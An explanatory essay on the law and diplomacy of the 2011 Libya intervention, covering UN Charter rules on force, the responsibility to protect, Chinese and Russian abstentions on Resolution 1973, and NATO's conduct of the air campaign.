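# The 2011 Libya intervention, the Chinese and Russian backlash, and protective justifications for force

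## When may states use force to protect people in another country?

In March 2011, the United Nations Security Council authorised states to use force to protect civilians in Libya, where Muammar Qadhafi's government was fighting an uprising. China and Russia could each have vetoed the resolution, but both abstained. A NATO-led air campaign followed, and by October rebels had overthrown and killed Qadhafi. China and Russia accused NATO of using its authority to protect civilians to remove the government instead, and both cited Libya when they vetoed resolutions on Syria. The dispute also bears on the newer question of whether either country would accept an attack on another country's AI programme if the attackers said they were protecting humanity.

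Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, bans members from threatening or using force against any state. Governments accept two exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which extends to helping another state under attack. Otherwise the Security Council must authorise the force. Foreign troops invited by the territory's own government do not breach the ban, because that government has consented. Nothing in the Charter gives one state a right to attack another to rescue people from their rulers.

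Chapter VII of the Charter gives the Council the power to authorise force. The Council must first determine, under Article 39, that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then impose measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade or transport links. If it considers that such measures would be or have proved inadequate, it may use force under Article 42. The drafters expected members to make troops available to the Council, but members never concluded the necessary agreements, so the Council authorises willing states to act, usually with the phrase "all necessary measures". Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in a state's domestic affairs but exempts enforcement under Chapter VII. Regional organisations, like individual states, need the Council's authorisation for enforcement.

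### How a resolution passes

A resolution of this kind needs nine votes in favour and no veto. A veto is a vote against a draft by one of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) when the draft would otherwise have passed. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a standard handbook, gives the example of a draft that the United States opposed but that fell short of nine votes anyway, so the US vote was not a veto.

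A permanent member's abstention does not block a resolution, although Article 27(3) requires nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which reads as though all five must vote yes. The future permanent members also gave that impression at the San Francisco conference of 1945, while still debating the matter in private. Sievers and Daws (2020) recount in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* how practice settled the question. In April 1946 the Soviet representative pointed out that a Soviet vote against a draft on Spain would block it, then abstained, and the Council declared the draft adopted. In August 1947 the Council's president described the rule as settled, and no member objected.

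South Africa argued before the International Court of Justice that a Security Council resolution was invalid because two permanent members had abstained on it. In *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), the Court rejected this argument, reasoning that a member that abstains "does not signify its objection to the approval of what is being proposed". In 1973 the Council adopted a resolution on a Middle East conference although no permanent member voted for it.

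A permanent member that abstains lets the resolution pass, whatever reservations its ambassador states. Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges abstainers to accept the decision on the same terms as supporters. An abstainer that later regrets its vote cannot withdraw the authorisation alone. Unless the authorisation has an expiry date, ending or narrowing it requires a new resolution, which any other permanent member can veto.

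### Humanitarian intervention, R2P and authorised force

Arguments about Libya often confuse ideas that have quite different legal standing. Humanitarian intervention is the use of force in another state, without its consent, to stop grave abuses of people there. Writers mostly use the term only for force that the Security Council has not authorised, and NATO's 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo is the usual example. Many critics called that campaign a violation of the ban on force, as the United Nations acknowledges in *About the Responsibility to Protect*. Supporters of humanitarian intervention point to Rwanda and Srebrenica, where outside powers failed to prevent massacres in the 1990s. In 2000, Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, asked how the world should respond to another Rwanda if humanitarian intervention really was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty.

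The responsibility to protect, or R2P, began as a response to Annan. In 2001, a commission set up by Canada proposed that sovereignty includes a state's duty to protect its own people, and that other states have a residual responsibility when a government cannot or will not do so. According to *Interpretative Challenges in the 2005 World Summit Outcome* (Sulyok, 2014), the commission meant to reframe the debate and marginalize the older doctrine of humanitarian intervention. At a UN summit in 2005, world leaders adopted a narrower version as a political commitment in a General Assembly resolution. The commitment draws on treaties and other law that already oblige states to prevent and punish atrocities, and it adds no new right to use force.

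Most uses of R2P language do not concern military force. For example, the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, in *R2P References in United Nations General Assembly Resolutions* (2025), lists a December 2025 resolution in which the Assembly recalled both North Korea's responsibility to protect its population from crimes against humanity and a UN inquiry's call for prosecutions.

Only the Council's authorisation lifts the ban on force, and the Council can give it without relying on R2P. In 1990, fifteen years before the summit, it authorised states to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. In the case of Libya, the Council authorised force and also invoked the Libyan authorities' responsibility to protect their population. *Libya and Responsibility to Protect* (2012), an essay in Ethics & International Affairs, points out that the Council did not mention a matching duty on other states to rescue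 that population. On that reading, R2P allowed the great powers to act but did not require them to.

### What leaders agreed in 2005

The agreement takes up two paragraphs of the 2005 World Summit Outcome. In paragraph 138, each state accepts a responsibility to protect its own populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. This includes preventing those crimes and incitement to them. Other states should encourage and help each state to meet this responsibility, and support the UN in building an early-warning capability.

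Paragraph 139 covers what outsiders do when that is not enough. The international community, acting through the UN, has a responsibility to use diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means. The leaders did not describe force, the last resort, as a responsibility. They declared themselves "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, including under Chapter VII, if peaceful means are not enough and a state's own authorities "manifestly fail" to protect people there from the same crimes. The Council is to decide "on a case-by-case basis", in cooperation with regional organisations as appropriate.

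Under the "case by case" wording, the Council may act in one country and decline to act in another, however clear the evidence of genocide. The paragraphs also set no rules for what happens after an authorisation, such as how much force is proportionate, who monitors its use and when an operation has to stop. In 2011, R2P therefore supplied no agreed standard for judging how states carried out a mandate, which left only the wording of the resolution.

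Paragraph 139 provides for force only through the Security Council, and the permanent members disagreed about whether other routes should remain open. *Constructing the Responsibility to Protect*, Pollentine's doctoral thesis on the negotiations, reports that Britain and the United States did not want to rule out action without the Council, while China and Russia wanted to guard against any language that allowed for it. British officials regarded their support for R2P as compatible with another intervention like the one in Kosovo. The final text satisfied both sides by mentioning only the Council without forbidding action outside it, so the prohibition has to come from the Charter.

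### What China and Russia accepted, and what they kept out

China had set out its position three months before the summit, in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on the United Nations* (2005). It accepted that each state has the primary responsibility to protect its population and that a massive humanitarian crisis is a legitimate concern of the international community, but said that "no reckless intervention should be allowed". It held that only the Security Council could decide on force, that regional organisations had to obtain the Council's authorisation beforehand, and that outsiders should respect the opinions of the country and the regional organisation concerned. The ministry opposed amending or reinterpreting Article 51, and rejected any general rule or criterion for the use of force as unrealistic and hugely controversial.

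These conditions grew out of older objections. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) says these included the fear that self-interested states would abuse the principle and the complaint that it would bring Western views and double standards into global politics.

The evidence on Russia is thinner. Pollentine relies largely on anonymous interviews with diplomats, who described Russia as generally opposed and said that both it and China would have been happy with no reference to R2P at all. Neither seriously tried to remove it. China cared more about the negotiations over a new Human Rights Council, and both states had steadily less to object to as the drafting went on. A draft from early August 2005 still referred to an "obligation" to act by means short of Chapter VII and a "shared responsibility" to take collective action. It also called on the permanent members not to use the veto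 in cases of genocide, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. All of this was gone by mid-September. The test for collective action also became stricter, changing from whether a state was "unable or unwilling" to protect its people to whether it was manifestly failing to do so. China and Russia strongly backed the reference to regional organisations because it raised the threshold for action.

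China and Russia share responsibility for these cuts with the other permanent members of the Security Council. The United States was equally determined to avoid a legal commitment, and none of the five wanted limits on its discretion in the Council. Together they secured a version of R2P that left their vetoes intact and did not oblige them to act.

Scholars disagree about how consistent China and Russia were in their views on R2P. Alex Bellamy held that China changed its mind late in August 2005, after the American ambassador John Bolton reopened the text, and that Russia followed. Pollentine put this to people at the centre of the talks, who denied it. They said the objections had been there throughout and became fully visible only when line-by-line bargaining began. The June position paper fits that account, at least for China. If Pollentine is right, both governments had accepted R2P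 grudgingly, on terms that left every decision about force to the Security Council, where they held vetoes, and Libya did not turn them from believers in R2P into opponents.

### Why the list of four crimes matters

The 2001 commission proposed a broader ground for protection, which would have covered populations facing "serious and irreparable harm" (New Lines Institute, *The Responsibility to Protect and the New Moral Minimum*). The 2005 summit narrowed this to the four crimes, and the negotiators repeated the list five times in two paragraphs. According to Pollentine, they did this deliberately to keep the scope narrow and the threshold high. China has insisted on the limit since then, telling a UN dialogue on R2P that no one should expand the concept (China, 2011) and later repeating the point (China, 2014).

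All four are crimes that people commit against other people. Genocide means acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. War crimes are serious violations of the laws of armed conflict. Crimes against humanity are grave abuses committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and ethnic cleansing is the forced removal of a group from an area. A government owes the responsibility to the populations in its care.

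Under a humanity-protective rationale, force against a state is justified because its conduct endangers people everywhere. A reckless laboratory or a dangerous machine might threaten far more lives than any massacre, but the state that shelters it need not be committing any of the four crimes covered by R2P, and most of the people at risk live in other countries. The term "crimes against humanity" covers attacks on civilians, not every danger to the human species. A government that invoked R2P to justify force against such a state would be asking other states to add a fifth item to a list they had deliberately limited to four.

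The Council can still act against wider dangers. In a separate part of the UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005), leaders recognised "a whole range of threats" that called for a collective response in accordance with the Charter. Article 39 does not list what counts as a threat to the peace either, so the Council could in principle declare almost any grave danger to be one and authorise force against it. The obstacle is political, because nine members have to agree and none of the permanent members can veto the decision. China's 2005 paper suggests that agreement might be hard to reach. On contagious disease, another danger that crosses borders and can arise without malice, the ministry noted that there was no universally recognised standard for calling it a threat to international peace, and advised the Council against repeating the work of other agencies.

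### Libya, 15 February to 17 March 2011

Few people expected Libya to become the test. Bellamy (2011), in *Libya and the Responsibility to Protect*, checked four lists of countries where specialists saw a risk of atrocities or a threat to minorities. Libya was on none of them, though one list named 68 countries. The sequence of events at the UN below comes mainly from its *Repertoire of the Practice of the Security Council*.

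- 15 February: Protests began in Benghazi, in eastern Libya, and violence then broke out across the country.
- 22 February: The Council met behind closed doors at the request of Libya's own representative. On the same day the UN human rights chief called for an international inquiry, and the Secretary-General's advisers on genocide and on R2P issued a joint statement.
- 25 February: Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told the Council that it was time to consider concrete action. Libya's representative pleaded with members for a swift and decisive resolution.
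- 26 February: The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1970, with China and Russia voting in favour. It demanded an end to the violence, referred Libya to the International Criminal Court, and imposed an arms embargo, travel bans and asset freezes under Article 41. It did not authorise force.
- March, before the second vote: The League of Arab States called for a ban on flights over Libya.
- 17 March: Deploring Libya's failure to comply, the Council adopted Resolution 1973, which authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. Ten members voted in favour, one more than the minimum, and none against. Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained.

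## Why did China and Russia let Resolution 1973 pass?

China and Russia both disliked the idea of force against a government that had not consented to it, yet both abstained on Resolution 1973 instead of vetoing it. The evidence of their reasons consists mostly of brief public statements, some made after the bombing had begun, and of analysts' attempts to work out the motives behind them.

### What both had already accepted in Resolution 1970

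China and Russia had already accepted strong measures against Libya on 26 February 2011, when they voted for Resolution 1970. The Council imposed sanctions and referred events in Libya since 15 February to the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Libya, China and Russia were not members of the court. The Council also recalled the Libyan authorities' responsibility to protect their population, according to the text in the United Nations' *In Swift, Decisive Action, Security Council Imposes Tough Measures on Libyan Regime* (2011). Under paragraph 6, if foreigners from countries outside the court took part in an operation in Libya that the Council had authorised, only their own country could prosecute them. Brazil voted for the resolution but expressed strong reservations about this exemption.

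Both governments explained their votes narrowly. According to the UN Security Council's *6491st meeting* (2011), Vitaly Churkin, Russia's ambassador to the UN, said that only political means could settle the crisis. He added that the resolution did not approve, even indirectly, forceful interference, which could make matters worse. Li Baodong, China's ambassador, cited the special situation in Libya and the views of Arab and African countries. Libya's own delegation had turned against Qadhafi and written to the Council in support of the measures. India and Nigeria said the letter had influenced them. Churkin and Li did not mention it, but the sanctions departed less from non-interference than they appeared to, because Libya's own representative had asked for them.

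Eleven of the fifteen Council members sponsored Resolution 1970. The other four, Brazil, China, India and Russia, later abstained on Resolution 1973. At the February meeting on Resolution 1970, the US ambassador, Susan Rice, cited President Obama's view that a leader who could stay in power only through mass violence against his own people had lost the legitimacy to rule and should leave at once. China and Russia therefore knew, almost three weeks before the second vote, that a likely participant in any military action wanted Qadhafi gone.

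### What Resolution 1973 authorised

By mid-March Qadhafi's forces were advancing on Benghazi. In Resolution 1973, whose full text is in the United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011), the Council determined that the situation was still a threat to international peace and security, which is the finding that Article 39 requires. It then acted under Chapter VII. The main provisions were these:

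- Paragraph 1: The Council demanded an immediate ceasefire and a complete end to violence and attacks against civilians. It addressed this demand to no party by name. In paragraph 3 it separately demanded that the Libyan authorities obey international law and let humanitarian aid through.
- Paragraph 2: The Council stressed the need for a solution that responded to "the legitimate demands of the Libyan people". It noted that the Secretary-General was sending an envoy and the African Union a committee of leaders, to help start a dialogue on political reform.
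- Paragraph 4: The Council authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect "civilians and civilian populated areas under threat of attack", including Benghazi. States could act alone or through regional organisations once they had notified the Secretary-General. They could not put "a foreign occupation force of any form" on any part of Libyan territory. The authorisation applied notwithstanding the arms embargo in Resolution 1970.
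- Paragraphs 6 to 8: The Council banned all flights over Libya, apart from aid, evacuation and a few other categories, and authorised states to take all necessary measures to enforce the ban.
- Paragraphs 4, 11 and 12: States using force had to inform the Secretary-General immediately. Those enforcing the flight ban also had to inform the head of the Arab League and supply a concept of operations. The Secretary-General had to report to the Council within seven days and then every month.

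Paragraph 4 of the resolution authorized more force than the no-fly zone for which it is often remembered. It allowed states to attack tanks or artillery that threatened a town, even if no Libyan aircraft had taken off. Paragraph 7 exempted their own flights for that purpose from the ban. Paragraph 4 also covered "civilian populated areas under threat of attack". An army can threaten a city by advancing on it, so states could strike before an assault began.

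Resolution 1973 set few limits on the use of force. States could use force only to protect civilians, and they could not occupy Libyan territory. The Council set no end date, named no commander and kept no power to approve targets. States had to report what they did but could act without seeking further approval. The Council neither called for Qadhafi's removal nor forbade it. It also did not require states to wait for the mediation in paragraph 2 before using force, or to stop once talks began.

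### The vote and the unanswered questions

The draft passed by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. The UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 1973 (2011)* (2011) lists Gabon, Nigeria and South Africa, the three African members, among the ten. A resolution needs nine votes, so if any two of them had abstained, the draft would have failed even without a veto.

Before the vote, the French foreign minister, Alain Juppé, told members they had very little time left, "perhaps only a matter of hours". Afterwards the Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, complained that work on the text had departed from the Council's usual practice. He said nobody had answered Russia's questions about who would enforce the measures, how, and within what limits. Russia had earlier pressed for a ceasefire resolution, which Churkin thought could have saved many lives, and he warned against destabilising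 the region further.

Li, who was presiding over the Council, said China always opposed the use of force while peaceful means remained. China had also asked specific questions and received no answers, so it had "serious difficulty" with the resolution. Li said China did not block it because it gave weight to the requests of the Arab League and the African Union.

China and Russia raised these objections at the meeting itself, before the war had gone badly for their position. India, which had no veto and so no need to justify withholding one, told the same meeting that it did not know who would enforce the measures, and that the Council was acting before it had received the report of the UN envoy to Libya. As permanent members, however, China and Russia could each have demanded an expiry date or tighter limits on targets and threatened a veto if the sponsors refused. Churkin and Li did not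 say whether they had tried.

The resolution's legal purpose was to protect civilians, but the speeches on the evening of the vote made it clear to China and Russia that several governments also wanted Qadhafi to go. Germany's ambassador, Peter Wittig, said the Council intended partly to tell Qadhafi and his associates that "their time is over". The British and Lebanese ambassadors said that the Libyan authorities had lost their legitimacy. The US ambassador, Susan Rice, defined the purpose more narrowly, as protecting Libyan civilians, and said that Libyans should decide their own future.

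### Did the African Union ask for this?

Li's appeal to the African Union is hard to reconcile with what the organisation had decided. On 10 March, a week before the vote, its Peace and Security Council met at the level of heads of state and government. The *Communiqué of the 265th meeting* (2011) condemned the indiscriminate use of force, called for an immediate end to hostilities and set up a committee of five heads of state to promote dialogue. It also reaffirmed the council's "rejection of any foreign military intervention, whatever its form", a position the African Union restated in a later report. China therefore cannot have been granting an African Union request for force. The preamble of Resolution 1973 mentions the communiqué, but only as the decision that had created the committee.

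Li's argument had some basis, though. All three African members had just voted yes. Nigeria's ambassador welcomed the ban on occupation and said that the African Union and the Arab League had condemned the situation in Libya with one voice. South Africa's ambassador said that the Council had acted responsibly, while supporting the African Union's mediation. UN records also differ on what Li claimed. According to the UN's press summary, Li cited the two organisations' "requests", but the word in the United Nations Repertoire is "position", which could cover the African Union's condemnation of the violence and its call for talks. Li could fairly cite the Arab League and the African governments on the Council, but the African Union itself had not supported military action.

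In June the African Union's committee told the Council that it fully supported both resolutions, but regretted that others had sidelined the African Union in a conflict that concerned it most. This makes the organisation's position less clear, but it can't explain China's vote, which took place three months earlier.

### The Arab League and the threat to Benghazi

The Arab League's request is the best-documented explanation for the abstentions. The League made the request on 12 March, the Council cited it in the resolution, and Li gave it as a reason on the night of the vote. Churkin did so too, according to *Russia on the military intervention in Libya* (2011), an analysis published six days later by OSW, a Warsaw research institute. The reason is also consistent with China's earlier positions. *Evolving Norms of Protection* (Shesterinina, 2016) lists Chinese statements from 2004 onwards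 that urged the Council to consider the views of regional organisations, and China's 2005 position paper asked for the same thing.

But the League had asked for less than the Council authorised. It wanted a no-fly zone for Libyan military aircraft and safe areas in places exposed to shelling. Brazil's ambassador objected that the resolution went beyond this request, and OSW reports that Churkin said much the same. The request explains why China and Russia could accept paragraphs 6 to 8. It is a weaker explanation for their acceptance of paragraph 4, although protecting safe areas from shelling might also have required bombing artillery.

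The advance on Benghazi may have made the difference. Britain's ambassador told the Council that the regime was on the verge of assaulting the city, and any state that vetoed the resolution would have shared the blame for a massacre there. The legal scholar Garwood-Gowers, whom Shesterinina quotes, lists the urgency created by Qadhafi's explicit threats against civilians among the circumstances that shaped Beijing's decision. Li referred to the "special circumstances" in Libya, but in the UN's summaries neither he nor Churkin mentioned Benghazi when explaining the abstentions. It is well documented that supporters of the resolution cited the danger to the city, but its influence on Beijing and Moscow is an inference.

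### Medvedev's decision and Putin's objection

President Dmitry Medvedev made the decision that Russia would abstain. On 21 March, two days after the air strikes began, he told reporters that the Foreign Ministry had acted on his instructions. According to Interfax's *Expressions like "crusades" unacceptable with respect to situation in Libya* (2011), he said that the resolution reflected Russia's understanding of the situation on the whole, "but not to the full extent". He called the abstention a "qualified refusal from vetoing", based on consequences that were "quite clear", and rejected any suggestion that Russia had not known what to do.

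Medvedev was replying to his prime minister, Vladimir Putin, who a few hours earlier had called the resolution "flawed and inadequate" in a statement that the Hoover Institution reproduces. Putin said it authorised anyone to take any measures against a sovereign state, and compared it to a medieval call to crusade. The Jamestown Foundation's *Putin and Medvedev Lead Opposing Coalitions in the Russian Elite* recounts that he placed Libya in a series of American wars that included Iraq, but presented his remarks as personal opinion because the constitution leaves foreign policy to the president. Medvedev called talk of crusades unacceptable. Qadhafi had also been using the word "crusade", and when journalists asked whom Medvedev had in mind, the president's spokeswoman said he meant Qadhafi "and everyone who uses such expressions", The Moscow Times (2011) reported. State television broadcast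 both Putin's and Medvedev's remarks.

The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, tried to agree with both of them. On 23 March it approved the decision not to veto, called for the fighting to stop as soon as possible, and said that some countries had used the resolution for "other purposes".

Russian officials were by then making two criticisms that are hard to reconcile. The Foreign Ministry had said on 20 March that the attacks went beyond the resolution, while Putin complained that the resolution allowed practically anything. If Putin read the text correctly, the attackers had hardly exceeded it, and Medvedev had knowingly let through a very broad permission. Medvedev's remark about clear consequences also suggests that he knew how broad it was, although a president defending a contested decision was unlikely to admit misjudging it.

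Medvedev chose to abstain, but his reasons are less certain. Trenin (2011), in *Resetting on the Libyan Front*, attributed the vote to Russia's improving relations with the United States since 2009 and its wish to stay on good terms with the European Union. According to Aspenia online's *Moscow’s Careful Stance on Libya* (2011), Russia gave up the ability to call the attackers lawbreakers. It had been able to do so when Western states attacked Yugoslavia and Iraq despite its opposition, because they had acted without a UN mandate.

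OSW put more weight on France, which led the push for intervention and whose friendship Moscow valued, and on Russia's image in the Arab world. It also thought abstaining was easier for Russia because Germany, Brazil, India and China did the same, which left the Western states responsible for the results. North Africa was of secondary importance to Russia, and OSW thought Moscow no longer expected Qadhafi to last. It did not rule out that Medvedev had decided somewhat hastily, after consulting few people.

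These explanations are informed guesses by people writing within days of the vote. They are hard to rank because they are compatible with one another, and Medvedev mentioned neither Washington nor Paris in the remarks that Interfax reported. His quarrel with Putin does show that another Russian leader might not have chosen to abstain. Cimmino (2011), in *Moscow’s Perspectives on War in Libya*, treated the quarrel and the firing of Russia's ambassador to Libya as signs of political change in Moscow, with a presidential election due in 2012. Because the abstention owed so much to Medvedev, it was a poor guide to how Russia would vote after he left the presidency.

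### Isolation, evacuation and status

Analysts of China's decision have relied mostly on Li's statement and the country's voting habits. Yun Sun, writing for the Stimson Center two weeks after the vote, argued that Beijing feared standing alone. China had used its veto only six times since 1971. When it vetoed sanctions on Burma in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, Russia did the same, and the regional organisations concerned did not fully support the sanctions. In March 2011 no major regional organisation sided with Libya. A veto would have exposed China to the charge of supporting bloodshed, for the sake of a government it had little reason to like. Libya had let Taiwan's president stop over in 2006 and had sent only a vice foreign minister to a China-Africa summit later that year. In 2009 its foreign minister had accused China of invading the continent.

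China had let through a Western-led war it disliked before. Sun also notes that when the Council authorised the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait in 1990, China abstained, partly in exchange for less Western hostility after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989.

Sun infers China's fear of isolation from past behaviour. This explanation is most convincing if Beijing expected Russia to abstain, but Sun offers no evidence of what the two governments told each other. OSW argues the reverse, that China's abstention made Russia's easier. The two accounts could both be right if the governments coordinated their votes, but neither Sun nor OSW shows that they did.

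China's evacuation of its citizens is better documented, but it ended two weeks before the vote on 17 March, which makes it a poor explanation for that vote. From 22 February, China used chartered aircraft and ships, diverted a navy frigate from anti-piracy duty off Somalia, and sent four military transport planes. Shesterinina reports that by 3 March it had brought home all 35,860 of its nationals in Libya. The evacuation may help to explain China's earlier vote for Resolution 1970, which urged Libya to let foreigners leave and asked other states to help, because thousands of Chinese citizens were still waiting to get out. By 17 March, the evacuation could have mattered only because it left fewer Chinese citizens at risk if bombing started, and Li did not make that connection.

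Shesterinina, who surveyed Chinese statements at the UN and Chinese media coverage, attributes China's abstention to principle. The survey found that officials did not invoke R2P to explain the abstention, and Shesterinina argues that they saw R2P as an unsettled concept that could not justify intervention. They had long accepted a different UN framework, the protection of civilians in armed conflict, which the Council had developed since the late 1990s. In 2000 the Council had recognised that deliberate attacks on civilians could threaten international peace and security, and so justify action. On this view, China could tolerate Resolution 1973 as an exceptional case of protecting civilians without endorsing R2P. But China also insisted that outsiders obtain the host state's consent, which Qadhafi's government had not given. The framework helps explain how China could defend its abstention,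 but is less helpful in explaining why China made an exception to its rule on consent.

Courtney Fung, a scholar of China's conduct at the UN, explains both of China's Libya votes by its concern for status, meaning its standing among the peers it cares about. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Fung identifies two such peer groups. One is the United States, Britain and France. The other is the Global South, represented by regional organisations and often the host state. These groups influence China most when an event has called its standing into question, when both groups want the same thing and no member dissents, and when they can penalise China socially for refusing.

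Fung applied this to Libya at a 2019 seminar that Singapore Management University wrote up. Qadhafi had defended his crackdown by comparing it to Tiananmen, apparently hoping for Chinese sympathy. The comparison backfired, because a neutral statement from Beijing would have looked like agreement and recalled China's isolation after 1989. The Western powers and the regional organisations all wanted to punish Qadhafi, so China voted for Resolution 1970. By 17 March the Arab League was becoming less united, so no vote on Resolution 1973 could please everyone, and China abstained.

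Unlike Sun's argument about isolation, this theory accounts for the change between the two votes. Fung's wider research draws on more than 200 interviews with UN officials and Chinese foreign-policy elites. But the change also has a simpler explanation, which is that the first resolution imposed sanctions and the second authorised war. Fung presented the account of the second vote as an interpretation, and parts of it are open to challenge. The clearest regional split in March was between the Arab League, which wanted a no-fly zone, and the African Union, which rejected intervention. Lebanon, the League's only member on the Council, voted yes. Fung also said that nobody had raised Libya as a threat to international peace and security, but the Council made that finding in Resolution 1973.

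Even taking status into account, Fung called it "really puzzling" that China let the resolution through. Beijing worries that regime change abroad could set a precedent for Tibet, Xinjiang or the Communist Party's own rule, and most observers had expected a veto. Two days after the vote, China's Foreign Ministry announced "serious reservations with part of the resolution", which Sun took to mean the open-ended permission to use force. In *Kremlin's Libya About-Face*, written three days later, Kuznetsova (2011) counted China, Russia and some Arab League states among the open critics of the intervention.

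## Did NATO go beyond what Resolution 1973 allowed?

The air strikes that stopped Qadhafi's army outside Benghazi in March 2011 fit Resolution 1973 on almost any reading. The dispute is mostly about the following seven months, when NATO kept bombing while the rebels advanced on cities Qadhafi still held, and several NATO members armed and advised the rebels. Neither the Security Council nor any court has ruled on whether this exceeded the mandate. Lawyers who have studied it disagree, mainly about how long a government that is losing a war remains a threat to civilians.

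### From Benghazi to Sirte

Libya's foreign minister announced a ceasefire on 18 March, but the army kept advancing and had reached the edge of Benghazi by the next morning. Liam Fox, Britain's defence secretary in 2011, recalled in the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) that French aircraft flew the first sorties on 19 March, two days after the vote. The aircraft hit government armour near the city. American and British vessels then fired more than 110 cruise missiles, mostly at air defences.

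US commanders coordinated these attacks until NATO took over in stages. According to NATO's *Operation UNIFIED PROTECTOR Final Mission Stats* (2011), the alliance began enforcing the arms embargo on 23 March and the no-fly zone on 25 March. On 31 March, NATO also took over the protection of civilians, which meant bombing ground forces.

Meanwhile, the African Union was trying to arrange a ceasefire. Its committee of heads of state had planned to fly to Libya on 20 March but could not get permission to cross the new no-fly zone. A delegation led by South Africa's president, Jacob Zuma, reached Tripoli on 10 April. Its plan called for an immediate end to the fighting, access for aid, protection of foreign workers and talks on a political transition. Qadhafi accepted it in principle. The next day the rebels' National Transitional Council rejected it in Benghazi because it did not require Qadhafi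 and his sons to leave.

The rebels had reason to doubt that Qadhafi would honor a ceasefire. He had already broken one, and his forces were besieging Misrata, a rebel-held port. But nobody tested his offer. The rebels depended on foreign air power, and the governments that supplied it did not make their help conditional on a truce.

The front lines moved slowly until August, when rebels advanced from the western mountains and entered Tripoli. They overran Qadhafi's compound there on 23 August. Loyalists held out in Bani Walid and in Sirte, Qadhafi's home town, for about two more months. On 20 October Qadhafi tried to escape Sirte in a convoy, which NATO aircraft bombed. Fighters from Misrata then captured Qadhafi and his son Mutassim separately. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the International Commission of Inquiry on Libya* (2014), whose findings date from March 2012,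 both men were wounded but alive at capture and died in rebel custody. The commission never received Qadhafi's autopsy report from the authorities and could not confirm that his death was an unlawful killing.

On 21 October, the day after Qadhafi died, NATO's governing council provisionally decided to stop its operation at the end of the month, according to the Atlantic Council's *NATO issues final Operational Update on Libya* (2011). On 27 October, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2016, which ended the authorisation at 11:59 p.m. Libyan time on 31 October. NATO ended its operation at the same time.

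### The scale of the bombing and the civilian dead

NATO counted more than 26,500 sorties, or individual aircraft flights. More than 9,700 were strike sorties, which were meant to find and attack targets but did not always involve releasing a weapon. NATO said it had destroyed over 5,900 military targets, including more than 600 tanks or armoured vehicles and more than 400 artillery pieces or rocket launchers. Human Rights Watch's *Unacknowledged Deaths* (2012) cites NATO's figure of 7,642 weapons used by its aircraft. These totals exclude the coalition's attacks before 31 March. Eighteen countries took part in the NATO operation, but aircraft from only eight dropped bombs.

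Two investigations counted the civilians these strikes killed. The UN commission examined 20 air strikes and found that five had killed 60 civilians and injured 55. It relied where possible on its own observations and first-hand accounts, and judged the evidence on a balance of probabilities, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. It could not begin substantive investigations until December 2011, months after most of the strikes.

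Human Rights Watch counted at least 72 dead in eight strikes on homes: 28 men, 24 children and 20 women. Between August 2011 and April 2012, its researchers visited every site where they knew NATO had killed civilians. They examined bomb fragments, death certificates and satellite images, and interviewed witnesses. Both counts include 34 people who died in the village of Majer on 8 August, so adding the totals would count them twice. The first bombs at Majer killed 16 people, and another then killed 18 who had come to help. Human Rights Watch found the remains of laser-guided bombs there, whose infrared system might have let the pilot see the rescuers.

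NATO described four of the five sites in the UN count as command posts or troop staging areas. The commission found no physical evidence of this, and witnesses denied it. Human Rights Watch found no sign of a military target at two of its eight sites and only possible signs at five, such as a military-style shirt in the rubble. It acknowledged that government forces or residents might have removed evidence. NATO told the commission that the government was using civilian buildings for military purposes, but it did not release enough information for either group to check individual strikes.

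Both investigations nevertheless credited NATO with taking great care. Qadhafi's officials claimed that NATO had killed 1,108 civilians but gave no names, dates or places. Mustafa Abdul Jalil, the head of the rebels' council, made the opposite error. NATO's *We answered the call* quotes him as saying that the strikes were so accurate "that civilians were not harmed". The low death toll is good evidence that NATO tried to obey the laws of war, which govern how armies fight. It is much weaker evidence that NATO kept to its mandate, because NATO could have bombed carefully for a purpose the Council had not approved.

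### How the aim widened

At first the governments leading the campaign said they would not use force to remove Qadhafi. President Obama ruled out military regime change in a speech on 28 March. On 14 April NATO's foreign ministers, meeting in Berlin, set three conditions for ending the operation. Qadhafi's forces had to stop attacking and threatening civilians, return to their bases and let humanitarian aid through. In theory, Qadhafi could have met all three and stayed in power.

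In a joint newspaper article published the next day, Obama, Britain's David Cameron and France's Nicolas Sarkozy wrote that their mandate was to protect civilians and "not to remove Qaddafi by force". But they also wrote that NATO had to keep up its operations "so long as Qaddafi is in power", to keep civilians safe and increase pressure on the government. This tied the end of the bombing to Qadhafi's departure, which the Berlin conditions had not done. A ceasefire that left him in office would no longer have been enough, even if the army had observed it.

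Outside governments also helped the rebels on the ground. Britain announced on 19 April that it would send military advisers to Benghazi, and France and Italy soon followed. In late June France acknowledged that it had parachuted weapons to rebels in the western mountains. Qatar, which took part in the air operation, also supplied arms, and its chief of staff said in October that hundreds of Qatari soldiers had served alongside the rebels. NATO said at the end of the operation that it had not put "boots on the ground", which was true of the alliance's own operation but not of all the countries in the coalition.

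Berti, a security researcher, describes in Sustainable Security's *Did Operation Unified Protector in Libya Strengthen R2P?* how NATO's strikes also shifted from disabling forces that could harm civilians to weakening the government's military power in general, while aircraft gave the rebels air cover. On 30 April a strike hit a house in Tripoli and, according to the Libyan government, killed a son and three grandchildren of Qadhafi. NATO said it had attacked a command building and did not target individuals.

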